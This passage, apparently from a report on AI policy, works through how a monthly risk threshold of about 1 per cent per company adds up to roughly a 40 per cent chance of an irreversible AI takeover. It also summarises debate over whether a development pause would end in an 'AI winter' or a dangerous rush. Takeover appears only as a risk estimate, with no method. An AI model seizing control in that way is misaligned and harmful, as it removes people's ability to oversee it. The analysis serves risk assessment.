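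The choice of threshold can hide a large risk. As an example, the AI Futures Project discusses a ceiling of about 1 per cent a month on each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies stayed at that level for 17 months, the combined chance would be

1 − 0.99^51,

or about 40 per cent. The group treats this as what the United States might achieve without China's cooperation, not as a safe level.

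People who want AI soon worry that a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter". In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people would not forget such a valuable technology. A collapse in investment would also shrink the overhang, since companies would buy fewer chips during the pause. Developers' spending commitments make a collapse less likely in the first few years, so a rush after a short pause seems the more immediate danger.
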